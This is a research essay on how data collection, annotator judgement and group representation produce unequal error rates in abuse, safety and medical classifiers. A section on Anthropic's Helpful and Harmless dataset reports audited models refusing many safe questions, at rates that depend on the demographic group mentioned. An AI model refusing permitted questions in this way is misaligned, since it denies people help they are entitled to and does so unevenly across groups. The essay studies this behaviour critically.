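Corpora of abusive language are easier to inspect because many are public. Their builders face a different problem because abuse is rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets were abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain between 10 and 300 abusive ones. None of the six datasets the paper examined was a purely random sample. Some builders started with a random sample and added posts that were likely to be abusive, for instance from users whom moderators had blocked. Others searched from the start for words or topics that attract abuse.

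Waseem and Hovy published the most widely used of the six datasets in 2016. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that the two researchers collected 130,000 tweets containing at least one of seventeen terms and labelled a sample of them as racist, sexist or neither. Many of the tweets were about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset. A single account wrote 99 percent of the tweets labelled racist, and two accounts wrote more than 70 percent of those labelled sexist.

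Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 percent of them, although at most 5 percent were abusive, so its false-positive rate was at least 68 percent. The same kind of classifier had scored 80.5 out of 100 on tweets from the dataset itself, measured by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of abuse that the classifier finds. Its scores on the five other datasets ranged from 53 to 62.

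Searches distort data about demographic groups in the same way as data about football fans. In a dataset from 2012, almost 80 percent of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of all posts with the word were abusive, abusive posts would have had to enter the dataset at 36 times the rate of harmless ones. In a Facebook dataset, common Arabic names were strongly associated with abuse. The corpora include these groups but lack the harmless conversation about them or among them.

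Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that Wiegand and colleagues had compared datasets from different websites, so differences between the websites might explain the results. They took two large collections, one from Wikipedia's discussion pages and one from the commenting platform Civil Comments, and drew samples of 20,000 posts from each, some at random and some by topic words. Sampling by topic lowered the F1 score for abusive posts from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia and from 33.7 to 28.9 on Civil Comments. With random samples, the gap between the two websites was 32 points. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source, which is also a choice about what to collect, can matter more than the sampling method. Their figures support this, though the loss of almost 14 points on Wikipedia is also substantial. Neither team measured errors by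 demographic group, so their results show that collection methods affect a classifier's errors, but not how large the resulting disparities between groups are.

According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), searching for offensive words raises the proportion of offensive posts in a dataset but lowers the proportion of those that are truly abusive. The search picks up swearing between friends as well as attacks.

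### Skew without a search: Anthropic's preference data

A corpus can acquire similar associations when its builders commission the text. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Developers use the dataset to teach chatbots which answers people prefer, and have trained more than 200 models with it. For the helpful part, about 73 percent of the data, paid workers asked a chatbot for advice and chose the better of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and identified the more harmful of the two. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm, so the content depended on what each worker considered harmful.

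The auditors searched both parts for 50 words that describe groups of people. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpful part. To see whether these differences affected behaviour, they trained three small, older language models without extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on the full dataset and another on a copy that excluded every prompt containing any of the 50 words. They then asked the models safe and unsafe questions and counted refusals. Refusing a safe question is the equivalent of a false positive, although a chatbot isn't a dedicated safety classifier.

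| Model | Safe questions refused, full data | Safe questions refused, filtered data | Unsafe questions refused, full data | Unsafe questions refused, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

In a separate test, the auditors changed only the group mentioned in each question. The GPT-2 model trained on the full data refused 92 percent of the safe questions when they mentioned African Americans and 88 percent when they mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30 percent with the word "young" and 20 percent with "older". Chehbouni and colleagues think these differences broadly follow the uneven spread of the words across the two parts of the dataset.

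The filtering experiment only partly supports this explanation. Removing the group words reduced refusals of safe questions in two of the three models, but all three also refused fewer unsafe questions. For GPT-2 the two rates fell by similar amounts, 10.5 and 12 percentage points, as they might if a threshold had been raised. Poor answers in the dataset probably contributed as well. The auditors read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmless part and judged only 11.8 percent acceptable. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the chatbot had failed to give a useful reply, and the rest were harmful. The trained models often apologised for not understanding, and the auditors' software may have counted these apologies as refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

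The abstract of a workshop version of *Beyond the Safety Bundle* called for "demographically-balanced preference datasets". The full paper's abstract calls for more nuanced, context-sensitive approaches to safety and no longer mentions balance. The experiment could not show whether balancing works, because it deleted the group words instead of balancing them, and Chehbouni and colleagues stress that they did not intend the filtered copy as an improved dataset. A direct test would add ordinary questions about Muslims, Jews and other groups to the helpful part, retrain the models and compare the refusal rates.

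## Whose judgement the labels record

The label on each item in a corpus depends on who gives it. An organisation chooses a few annotators from everyone who could judge the item, gives them one written policy and applies one rule when they disagree. A corpus is therefore a sample of judgements as well as of items. If annotators consistently misjudge a group's comments or pictures, collecting more of that material and labelling it the same way only gives the classifier more examples of the same mistake.

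### How several opinions become one label

Written policies differ even between organisations that fight the same crime. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations that deal with CSAM or terrorist content. One organisation's database accepts only material showing severe abuse of real children under 13. Another organisation sorts images into child pornography, animal pornography and other, and a third adds up to 21 tags for details such as estimated age. An image of a 15-year-old could therefore be accepted into one database and rejected from another, even if the reviewers for both followed their instructions.

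The rule for settling disagreement between annotators, commonly majority vote, also affects the labels. In the invented example below, five annotators (A to E) label three comments. Only D and E belong to the group that the comments are about.

| Comment | A, B and C | D and E | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat against the group | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Veiled insult that members recognise | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
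| Reclaimed slur between friends | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |

D and E agree with each other every time, but the final label matches their view only for the threat. A classifier trained on the last column, which doesn't record the disagreement among annotators, learns to miss the veiled insult and flag the friendly remark.

Recruiting annotators in proportion to the population does not solve this. If a group makes up a tenth of the annotators and five people chosen at random label each item, members of the group form a majority on fewer than one item in 100. If the group makes up half of the annotators, its members form a majority on half of the items, and the label of a disputed item depends on which five people see it. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) adds that a pool of annotators can match the population while many items go only to people from the largest groups.

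### Carelessness, missing knowledge and real disagreement

Annotators may disagree because some are careless, because some know a dialect or a community better than others, or because they have different views of what is harmful. An organisation can screen out careless annotators, and it can address missing knowledge by using different annotators or giving better instructions. But if well-informed people disagree about what is harmful, somebody has to decide whose view the classifier should follow, because more data won't settle the question.

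Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study differences in how people judge safety. One part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each conversation was rated by the same 123 people in the United States, who came from several age and ethnic groups, whereas most projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation. The raters answered 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a person answered "yes" to any of them, that person was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

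The team discarded the work of 19 people for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. Such screening can also remove sincere opinions. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed ratings of the same conversations and 990 other conversations. They looked for people who disagreed with the rest unusually often, then checked those people's answers by hand. Someone from a small group with a consistent minority view could look careless by this measure. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error, poor task design and unclear items needs more work.

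Safety ratings can depend heavily on who gives them. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 annotators, 61 rated the reply unsafe, including 70 percent of the Black annotators and 36 percent of the white ones. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. The ratings can't show whether the other annotators missed the reference or understood it and considered the reply harmless.

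Majority vote would widen this difference. At those rates, a panel of three Black annotators would label the conversation unsafe about 78 percent of the time and a panel of three white annotators about 30 percent, a gap of 48 percentage points, compared with 34 between individual annotators.

Replacing ordinary annotators with experts also changes many labels. For each of the 350 conversations, a trust and safety expert chose a label and five other experts checked it. This label differed from the ordinary annotators' majority label in 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent the expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, and in 4 percent it was the other way round. Using the expert labels would therefore add many more unsafe examples to a classifier's training data. These experts also write the guidelines for annotators, so part of the gap may come from their knowledge of the policy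 rather than from a different sense of what is harmful.

### How much demographic traits explain

If people's judgements closely followed their demographic traits, a developer could correct the labels by recruiting the right mix of annotators. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, found some evidence that judgements follow these traits. They recruited 262 Americans who matched the population by sex, age and race, and asked them to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. The resulting dataset, part of a larger collection called POPQUORN, has 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. With the comment and other traits held equal, Black annotators' ratings averaged about 0.29 points higher than white annotators'. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

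Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with older scores for the same comments. The white annotators' averages correlated with the older scores at 0.66, and the Black and Asian annotators' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens concluded that the earlier annotators were probably mostly white. This may be right, but a sample that mirrors the US population has far fewer Black and Asian annotators than white ones. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, which lowers the correlation even if the groups see the comments the same way.

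The analysis made the differences between groups look more statistically certain than they were. Each person rated about 50 comments, and someone who is easily offended will tend to give high ratings to all 50. An analysis that treats these ratings as independent counts that person as 50 pieces of evidence about a whole group. Maurer and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each annotator. The estimated differences barely changed, but their standard errors more than tripled, and none of the differences remained statistically significant.

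For example, the estimated gap between Black and Asian annotators was 0.18 points in the original kind of analysis and 0.19 in the new one, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. The true gap could be zero or as large as half a point, so a sample of 262 people is too small to tell whether race makes a difference.

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues studied four datasets of harmful language, including POPQUORN, and accounted for each comment's wording. No demographic trait alone had a clear effect on ratings in POPQUORN or in a hate speech dataset, but some combinations of traits and wording did. In POPQUORN, for instance, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

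The team also split the annotators of a third dataset into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. So even a carefully balanced group of annotators may give labels that another group with the same demographics would not.

Homan and colleagues allowed for individual baselines in their analysis of 252 annotators from the United States and India. Race alone had no clear effect on whether people rated a conversation unsafe, but race combined with gender did. East Asian women were about 54 percent less likely than white men to choose unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to choose it than white annotators of either sex. Some of the most striking results rest on very few people, since only ten annotators were Indigenous. The whole model explained 60.4 percent of the variation with or without interactions between the traits, so the combinations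 describe particular subgroups but add little to prediction overall.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, make the strongest case that annotators' demographics explain little about their ratings. They trained Llama 3, an openly available language model, to predict the ratings of 2,614 individual annotators in five datasets, including POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and the 350 DICES conversations. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

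When the model predicted how annotators it had seen in training would rate new texts, their demographic traits helped a little and their identification numbers helped much more. Adding the traits to the numbers brought no further gain. For annotators the model had not seen, using the traits was hardly better than using the text alone. The benefit of the traits came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. For them, a description such as "Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree" identified one person, and the model had learned how that individual rates.

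Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached the opposite conclusion using more detailed profiles, which included political ideology and sexuality. Their best model without demographic information scored 60.8 out of 100 on F1 when predicting individual hate speech labels, and their best model with it scored 72.5. On a toxicity dataset, the scores were 54.3 and 64.5. But they held out texts rather than annotators, and nearly every annotator in the hate speech test had also supplied training labels. A detailed profile identifies a person more reliably than a short one, so these gains may have the same explanation as the gains Orlikowski and colleagues found.

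The content of an item also seems to affect its label much more than who the annotator is. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variation in a set of sexism labels. Annotators' gender and age had no significant effect, but their ethnicity and region did.

Demographic traits are therefore poor predictors of an individual annotator's labels. They can still affect how a classifier treats a group, because an average over thousands of items includes many that nearly everyone judges alike and can hide a few that divide people sharply, such as the lynching conversation. Small differences can also decide a close vote, and the mix of men and women mattered a great deal in Chen and Lee's simulated moderation teams. But quotas based on census categories are a crude remedy. Having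 many annotators for disputed items, including people who know the dialect or community in question, would probably help more.

### Training on one group's judgements

In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the idea that a classifier serves a group best when it is trained on that group's own judgements. They showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. Each worker judged 20 pairs. The team had picked the 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed most, so the answers varied more than they would for ordinary comments.

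People aged 38 or older had 15% lower odds of accepting unequal treatment than younger people, and people whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds than those with a bachelor's degree. Gender and race had no significant effect on people's own opinions. Because each person gave 20 answers, the effects of age and education may be less certain than they look, for the same reason as in POPQUORN.

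The team then trained separate classifiers on the answers of different groups. The choice of group changed the predictions, but a classifier trained on one group's answers usually predicted that group's answers no better than the other classifiers did. Some groups' answers, such as those of people aged 38 or older, were easier to predict regardless of which group supplied the training data. These results weaken the case for matching annotators to the group a classifier is meant to serve, although the experiment covered opinions about fair treatment, not labels for harm.

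A form of balance did help when Agis Lerner and colleagues combined the groups' classifiers with equal weight, regardless of how many labels each group had supplied. For people who belonged to several groups, the combination predicted answers better than a single classifier trained on all the answers together. This improved predictions of what annotators think, which is different from reducing the errors that affect the people who write the comments or are targeted by them.

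### How far police experts agree

Trained specialists label abuse imagery using a legal definition, so their labels might seem less open to dispute. Rottier and colleagues tested this with the Dutch National Police. An officer selected and classified 2,031 images and videos, which two colleagues then reviewed. All three sort such material as part of their jobs. They had to put each item into one of three categories: CSAM, animal pornography or other. The two colleagues could not see earlier votes for about half of the items, but could for the rest.

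The simplest measure is the share of items on which the two reviewers agreed. But people who put most items in the same category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two reviewers each put 80 percent of items in one category and 20 percent in another, they will agree by chance on 68 percent, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The published figures imply about this much chance agreement when the votes were hidden. The reviewers agreed on 89.4 percent, so kappa is about (0.894 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.67.

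| | Earlier votes hidden | Earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 1,000 | 1,031 |
| Observed agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Chance agreement (calculated from the other figures) | 68% | 73% |
| Kappa, all items | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, images only | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, videos only | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Agreement was clearly higher when the votes were visible. One reviewer admitted to looking at other people's answers when in doubt, and Rottier and colleagues warn that visible votes can hide uncertainty. However, the reviewers saw different items in the two conditions, so the items with visible votes may also have been easier. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels. The study defined the truth as three matching votes, so there was no independent way to check whether the three people were right.

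With the votes visible, at least one of the three reviewers disagreed in about 8 percent of cases. Rottier and colleagues discuss this figure as if it were a false-positive rate, but a split vote doesn't show which side is wrong. The rate might also have been higher if the reviewers had voted independently, but the police system could not supply the first officer's votes for the other half of the items.

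Afterwards, the two colleagues discussed 49 disputed items with the researchers. The most common topic was whether an image belonged to a known series. Under Dutch case law, a picture that looks innocent by itself can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series with at least one explicit image. Sometimes one reviewer recognised the series from its setting or logo and the other did not. In those cases the reviewers disagreed because one knew more, and a classifier that receives only the single picture would lack the same information. Other disputes were about whether a pose was sexual or playful, which is closer to a real disagreement about harm. Workload also contributes to mistakes. One reviewer had looked at 120,000 images the day before and had probably missed something.

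Age was almost as common a difficulty. The reviewers judged it from skin, teeth and physical development, and found this harder in blurred pictures and across ethnic groups. One said that a person's Asian appearance made age harder to estimate. When reviewers could not be sure that someone was under age, they tended to choose "other", even if they suspected it. This protects against false accusations, but it could also give more images of real victims from some ethnic groups a label that a classifier would learn as harmless.

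Disputed images can also disappear from the harmful part of a corpus. One organisation in the interviews adds an image to its permanent database only after three reviewers give the same answer, and leaves the rest in a queue. A corpus drawn from that database would contain fewer images of the children whose age its reviewers find hardest to judge. Rottier and colleagues did not count disagreements by ethnicity or train a classifier, so their study identifies a way labelling could raise false-negative rates for some groups but does not show that it has.

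## Too few examples from a group, or none

Even if every label is correct, a classifier may make more mistakes on one group because its corpus contains too few examples from that group. This is usually what people mean when they call a corpus unrepresentative. Whether collecting more examples from the group helps depends on how much of its error comes from the shortage.

### Three sources of error

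Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

The definitions of variance, bias and noise assume that a developer collects many corpora of the same size in the same way and trains one classifier on each. Variance is the error caused by chance differences between the corpora. If each corpus contains only five examples of a dialect phrase, some classifiers will learn that the phrase is hostile and others that it is friendly. Bias, which here does not mean prejudice, is the error that arises when the classifiers' majority decision differs from the best possible decision, for instance because the type of model is too simple for the group's material. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible decision, given the classifier's input. If the same sentence is a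 threat half the time and a joke the other half, a classifier given only that sentence will be wrong half the time.

For yes-or-no decisions, variance lowers the error when the majority decision is wrong, because a classifier that differs from the majority is then right.

The split also works for false-positive and false-negative rates. The disparity between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, as in this invented example:

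| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Group B | 7% | 3% | 6% | 16% |

More examples reduce only the variance. With unlimited examples from both groups, the error rates would fall to 6 and 10 percent, and the gap would shrink from 9 percentage points to 4. Removing the bias would require a more flexible model, and reducing the noise would require new information, such as the rest of the conversation. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no classifier can have equal error rates for both unless it receives more information or performs worse than it could.

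All of this measures error against the recorded labels, so mistakes that a classifier learns from its annotators don't count.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, without changing the mix of men and women, cut the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates by 40 percent. When the researchers extrapolated to an unlimited amount of data, gaps of about 4 points in false-negative rates and 8 points in false-positive rates remained. One estimate put the noise at 10 to 19 percent for men and 4 to 7 percent for women, so part of the gap was probably unrelated to the size of the dataset.

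A second experiment predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4 percent of the data, compared with 70.8 percent for White patients, so a small share of the data doesn't necessarily mean high error. Differences in death rates don't explain the pattern either, because Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different error rates.

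### How error falls as examples accumulate

Variance shrinks as a group's examples accumulate, but at a decreasing rate. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the relationship with this formula:

error of a group ≈ σ² ÷ (n_g)^p + τ² ÷ n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. Researchers estimate the other values from experiments. The first term covers what a classifier can learn only from the group's own examples, such as its slang. The second covers what it can learn from any group's examples, such as what an ordinary threat looks like. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data is added, and corresponds to the noise and lasting bias in Chen and colleagues' split.

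Suppose the group term is 3 divided by the square root of n_g. A group with 900 examples then has an excess error of 3 ÷ 30 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. A group with 90,000 examples has an excess error of 3 ÷ 300 = 0.01, or 1 point. The table compares several ways of changing the corpus and leaves out the other two terms.

| Corpus | Excess error, group A | Excess error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
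| 90,000 from A, 900 from B | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 900 more from A | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 900 more from B | 1.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Nine times as many from each | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Same total, half from each | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 900 from each | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Adding 900 examples from group B yields an improvement of nearly 3 points, while adding 900 from group A yields almost none. Growing the corpus ninefold while keeping each group's share the same removes two thirds of the gap. The last two rows are both balanced, but the final one was balanced by deleting 99 percent of group A's examples. Balancing a corpus by deletion can close a gap without improving results for any group.

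Rolf and colleagues also derive the mix that gives the lowest average error across the whole population. If the exponent p is the same for all groups, each group's ideal share of the corpus is proportional to

(population share × σ²)^(1 ÷ (p + 1))

If two equally difficult groups make up 10 and 90 percent of the population and p is 0.5, overall accuracy is highest when the smaller group supplies about 19 percent of the examples. Even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should therefore not copy the population's proportions in this case. If σ is zero for every group, all mixes are equally good.

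The exponent p determines how many more examples it takes to shrink the group term. When p is 0.5, as in the worked example, halving the term takes four times as many examples. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets and found an exponent of about 0.5 in only one, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles. In the other four, which covered skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.21. For skin lesions, it was 0.20 for patients aged 55 or older and 0.13 for younger ones. At those values, halving the group term would take 32 times as many images for the older patients and about 200 times as many for the younger ones.

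Such estimates are unreliable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values. When Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to fit the same formula to other data in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, small changes in the procedure greatly changed the results. One reason was that performance on some groups didn't improve at all with more examples, so there was no curve to fit.

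The formula also assumes that more data never hurts. In Rolf and colleagues' skin data, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from one study that contained only benign lesions. On images from the other studies, the model ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 90.5 percent of the time when trained without that study and 89.0 percent of the time when trained with it. This measure is called AUC, and guessing would score 50 percent.

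### When one rule has to serve two groups

Besides supplying few examples, a small group has little influence on what the model optimizes. Standard training minimizes average error over the corpus, and each group counts towards that average according to its share. This weighting doesn't disadvantage the small group if the same rule is right for everyone, but if the groups need different rules, the model learns the larger group's rule.

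The Portuguese word "bicha" is a slur in Brazil but means "queue" in Portugal. Suppose 1,000 comments in a corpus contain the word, with 900 abusive ones from Brazil and 100 harmless ones from Portugal, and nothing else in the text reveals the country. A classifier that flags all of them makes 100 mistakes, while one that passes all of them makes 900. Training therefore produces the classifier that flags them all, and every harmless comment from Portugal that contains the word becomes a false positive.

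A corpus ten times as large with the same mix would give the same result. With 500 comments from each country, flagging and passing would produce equally many errors, so every decision for one country would still be wrong, and chance would determine which country. The classifier needs information about where a comment comes from. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the problem is noise, because no classifier that uses only the text can do better.

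Training a separate classifier for each group is another possible solution, but it leaves each classifier with less data. When Chen and colleagues tried it in preliminary tests, error rates rose for both groups. In other cases, training one model on combined data makes predictions worse. In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman predicted cardiovascular disease with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors. Adding data from younger people worsened its predictions for people over 50, and the researchers recommend a separate model for older people if a developer uses this method. A more flexible model that combines many decision trees did not have this problem.

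A developer who tracks only average error may not notice that a group is poorly served. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, average error stayed almost flat across a wide range of group proportions in the training data, while the errors of individual groups changed considerably. This also means that a developer can often increase a poorly served group's share of the data with little loss of overall accuracy.

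When new examples aren't available, developers can reweight the ones they have. Rolf and colleagues tested two such methods. One weights each group by its share of the population, and the other concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error. Both helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data, but even then a better mix of real examples helped more. Weighting by population share worsened predictions of book ratings.

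### What happened when researchers changed the mix

If a shortage of examples were the main cause of unequal error rates, giving the smaller group a larger share of the training data should narrow or close the gap. Several teams have tested this in controlled experiments, mostly in medicine, with mixed results.

Vethman and colleagues used Lifelines, a health study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands, to predict who would develop cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes over the following years. They varied one group's share of the training data from 0 to 100 percent while keeping the total number of people and the proportion who fell ill the same. They repeated this 20 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

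For cardiovascular disease, the mix of ages in the training data affected the predictions. Predictions for people over 50 improved as their share of the data rose to about half, then levelled off. Predictions for younger people got worse only when older people supplied more than about 60 percent. For both sex and education level, the model predicted better for one group than the other, and the gap stayed about the same whatever the mix. For diabetes, none of the three traits had a clear effect. The researchers could not test the effect of ethnicity because only 1.3 percent of the participants were migrants from non-Western countries, compared with nearly 15 percent of the Dutch population.

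Borza and colleagues found similar limits when they predicted recovery in intensive care. They built training sets of 2,000 patients with different mixes of groups, drawing at random from all the hospitals in their data. Giving a group a larger share usually improved the predictions for that group, or at least didn't worsen them. Some mixes made the predictions equally good for both age groups, but for ethnicity and gender, the predictions were better for the same group at every mix.

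Their theoretical analysis suggests why equal numbers may not be enough. In a simplified model with a single input, two groups have equal expected error when

n₀ ÷ n₁ = σ₀² ÷ σ₁²

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how noisy each group's labels are. If one group's labels are three times as noisy by this measure, it needs nine times as many examples. A balanced corpus is right only if the noise is equal, and for a very noisy group the required number may exceed anything the developer can collect.

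How the data was sampled also mattered. When Borza and colleagues had to sample whole hospitals rather than individual patients, raising one ethnic or gender group's share above its natural level made predictions worse for everyone. They attribute this to site-by-site sampling itself. A plausible reason is that a hospital chosen for its patients' ethnicity also differs in other ways. A moderation team that makes up a shortage of examples from one group by using a single forum or hotline could have the same problem.

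In a separate test on incomes, changing the groups' shares of the training data had little effect unless one group was nearly absent. Using more and deeper decision trees narrowed the gaps and generally raised overall accuracy, although the most complex models lost some of that gain. Much of the disparity apparently came from a model that was too simple.

Balancing the training data did work for one trait, sex, in classifying skin lesions. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. They used seven mixes of men and women, from all male to all female, and tested each classifier on equal numbers of both. The standard model did better on men when the training data was mostly male, and about equally well on both sexes when the data was balanced. Unexpectedly, it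 also did about equally well on both when only 5 percent of the training images came from men. A 5 percent share was enough for men but not for women, and the number of examples alone can't explain that difference.

The results for age were different. Predictions were most accurate for patients aged 50 or younger, whether the training data came mostly from younger patients, mostly from older patients or evenly from five age brackets. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of disease in older skin. If so, the gap exists because images of older skin are harder to classify, and collecting more of them would help only to a limited extent.

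These comparisons are descriptive, because the team repeated each one with five random splits of the data but did no formal significance tests. The mostly old training set had 2,348 images, about half as many as the mostly young one, so some differences between the mixes may be due to the number of images. On two outside datasets, the classifiers were less accurate and the gaps between men and women followed different patterns.

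An earlier evaluation of a commercial skin cancer classifier found no significant gap between the sexes, although most of its training images came from men. Raumanns and colleagues point out that the classifier was trained on more than 150,000 images, far more than they used. The result fits the scaling formula, in which the number of examples from a group matters rather than its share, because even a third of 150,000 images is 50,000.

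Researchers may also balance the wrong trait. A 2018 audit found that three commercial services for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for anyone else. Many people blamed training sets full of light-skinned celebrities. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested whether skin tone itself was responsible. On 1,204 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe, IBM's classifier was right for 82.5 percent of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5 percent of every other group.

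The team then digitally lightened just the skin in photographs of 212 dark-skinned women. Depending on the method, only 5 or 9 more women received the correct label. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women produced at most 2 new mistakes. Short hair did not seem to explain the gap either. Although 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair, the gap persisted in other classifiers that saw only the face, with the hair cropped out. Further analysis pointed to make-up and the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks.

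A developer who counted only skin tones could therefore add thousands of photographs of dark-skinned celebrities wearing make-up and still lack the kinds of faces that the classifier gets wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers on different mixes of photographs, so their experiment can't show which additional photographs would have helped.

None of these systems is a safety classifier. A biopsy is also a firmer basis for a label than an annotator's opinion, and a patient's sex is easier to establish than the group a comment targets. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to their size in moderation. But sample size affects any model that learns from examples, and developers of safety classifiers also need to test whether a group's share of the training data matters before spending money to change it.

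### A balancing experiment on toxic comments

Alloula and colleagues included one real moderation task in their experiments. They first trained BERT, a language model, to recognise toxic comments from the Civil Comments platform. They then trained it further on sets of equal size, in which the share of comments mentioning a given group rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points. They repeated each run nine times. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight.

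The table shows the gain in percentage points when a type of comment goes from none of the training set to all of it. Each figure comes from straight lines fitted to the results and is an average for the two types of comment in the split.

| How the comments were split | Gain, whole model retrained | Gain, only last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
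| Mentions race or not | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Mentions religion or not | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mentions gender or not | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Before or after 2017 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| At random | 0.8 | −0.1 |

When the researchers retrained the whole model, representation in the training data clearly mattered for comments about sexual orientation and, to a lesser extent, race and religion. The gain for gender was only slightly larger than for a split by date. When they retrained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal description of a comment into a decision, representation made almost no difference to accuracy. How much the same additional data helps can therefore depend on how much of the model a developer retrains.

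Part of the gain may come from training on more toxic comments. About 26 percent of the comments that mention sexual orientation were toxic, compared with 11 percent of the others, so a training set with more of them also had a higher proportion of toxic comments. Unlike Vethman and colleagues, Alloula and colleagues did not keep that proportion constant. Balanced accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, so the gain could come from a reduction in either or both. The experiment didn't cover groups of comment authors.

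To explain why the model needs training examples for some groups but not others, Alloula and colleagues examined the lists of numbers it uses to represent comments. They compared toxic comments that mention a group with toxic comments that don't, and did the same for harmless comments. If the representations of the two sets are similar, the model can apply what it learns from one set to the other; otherwise, it needs examples of both.

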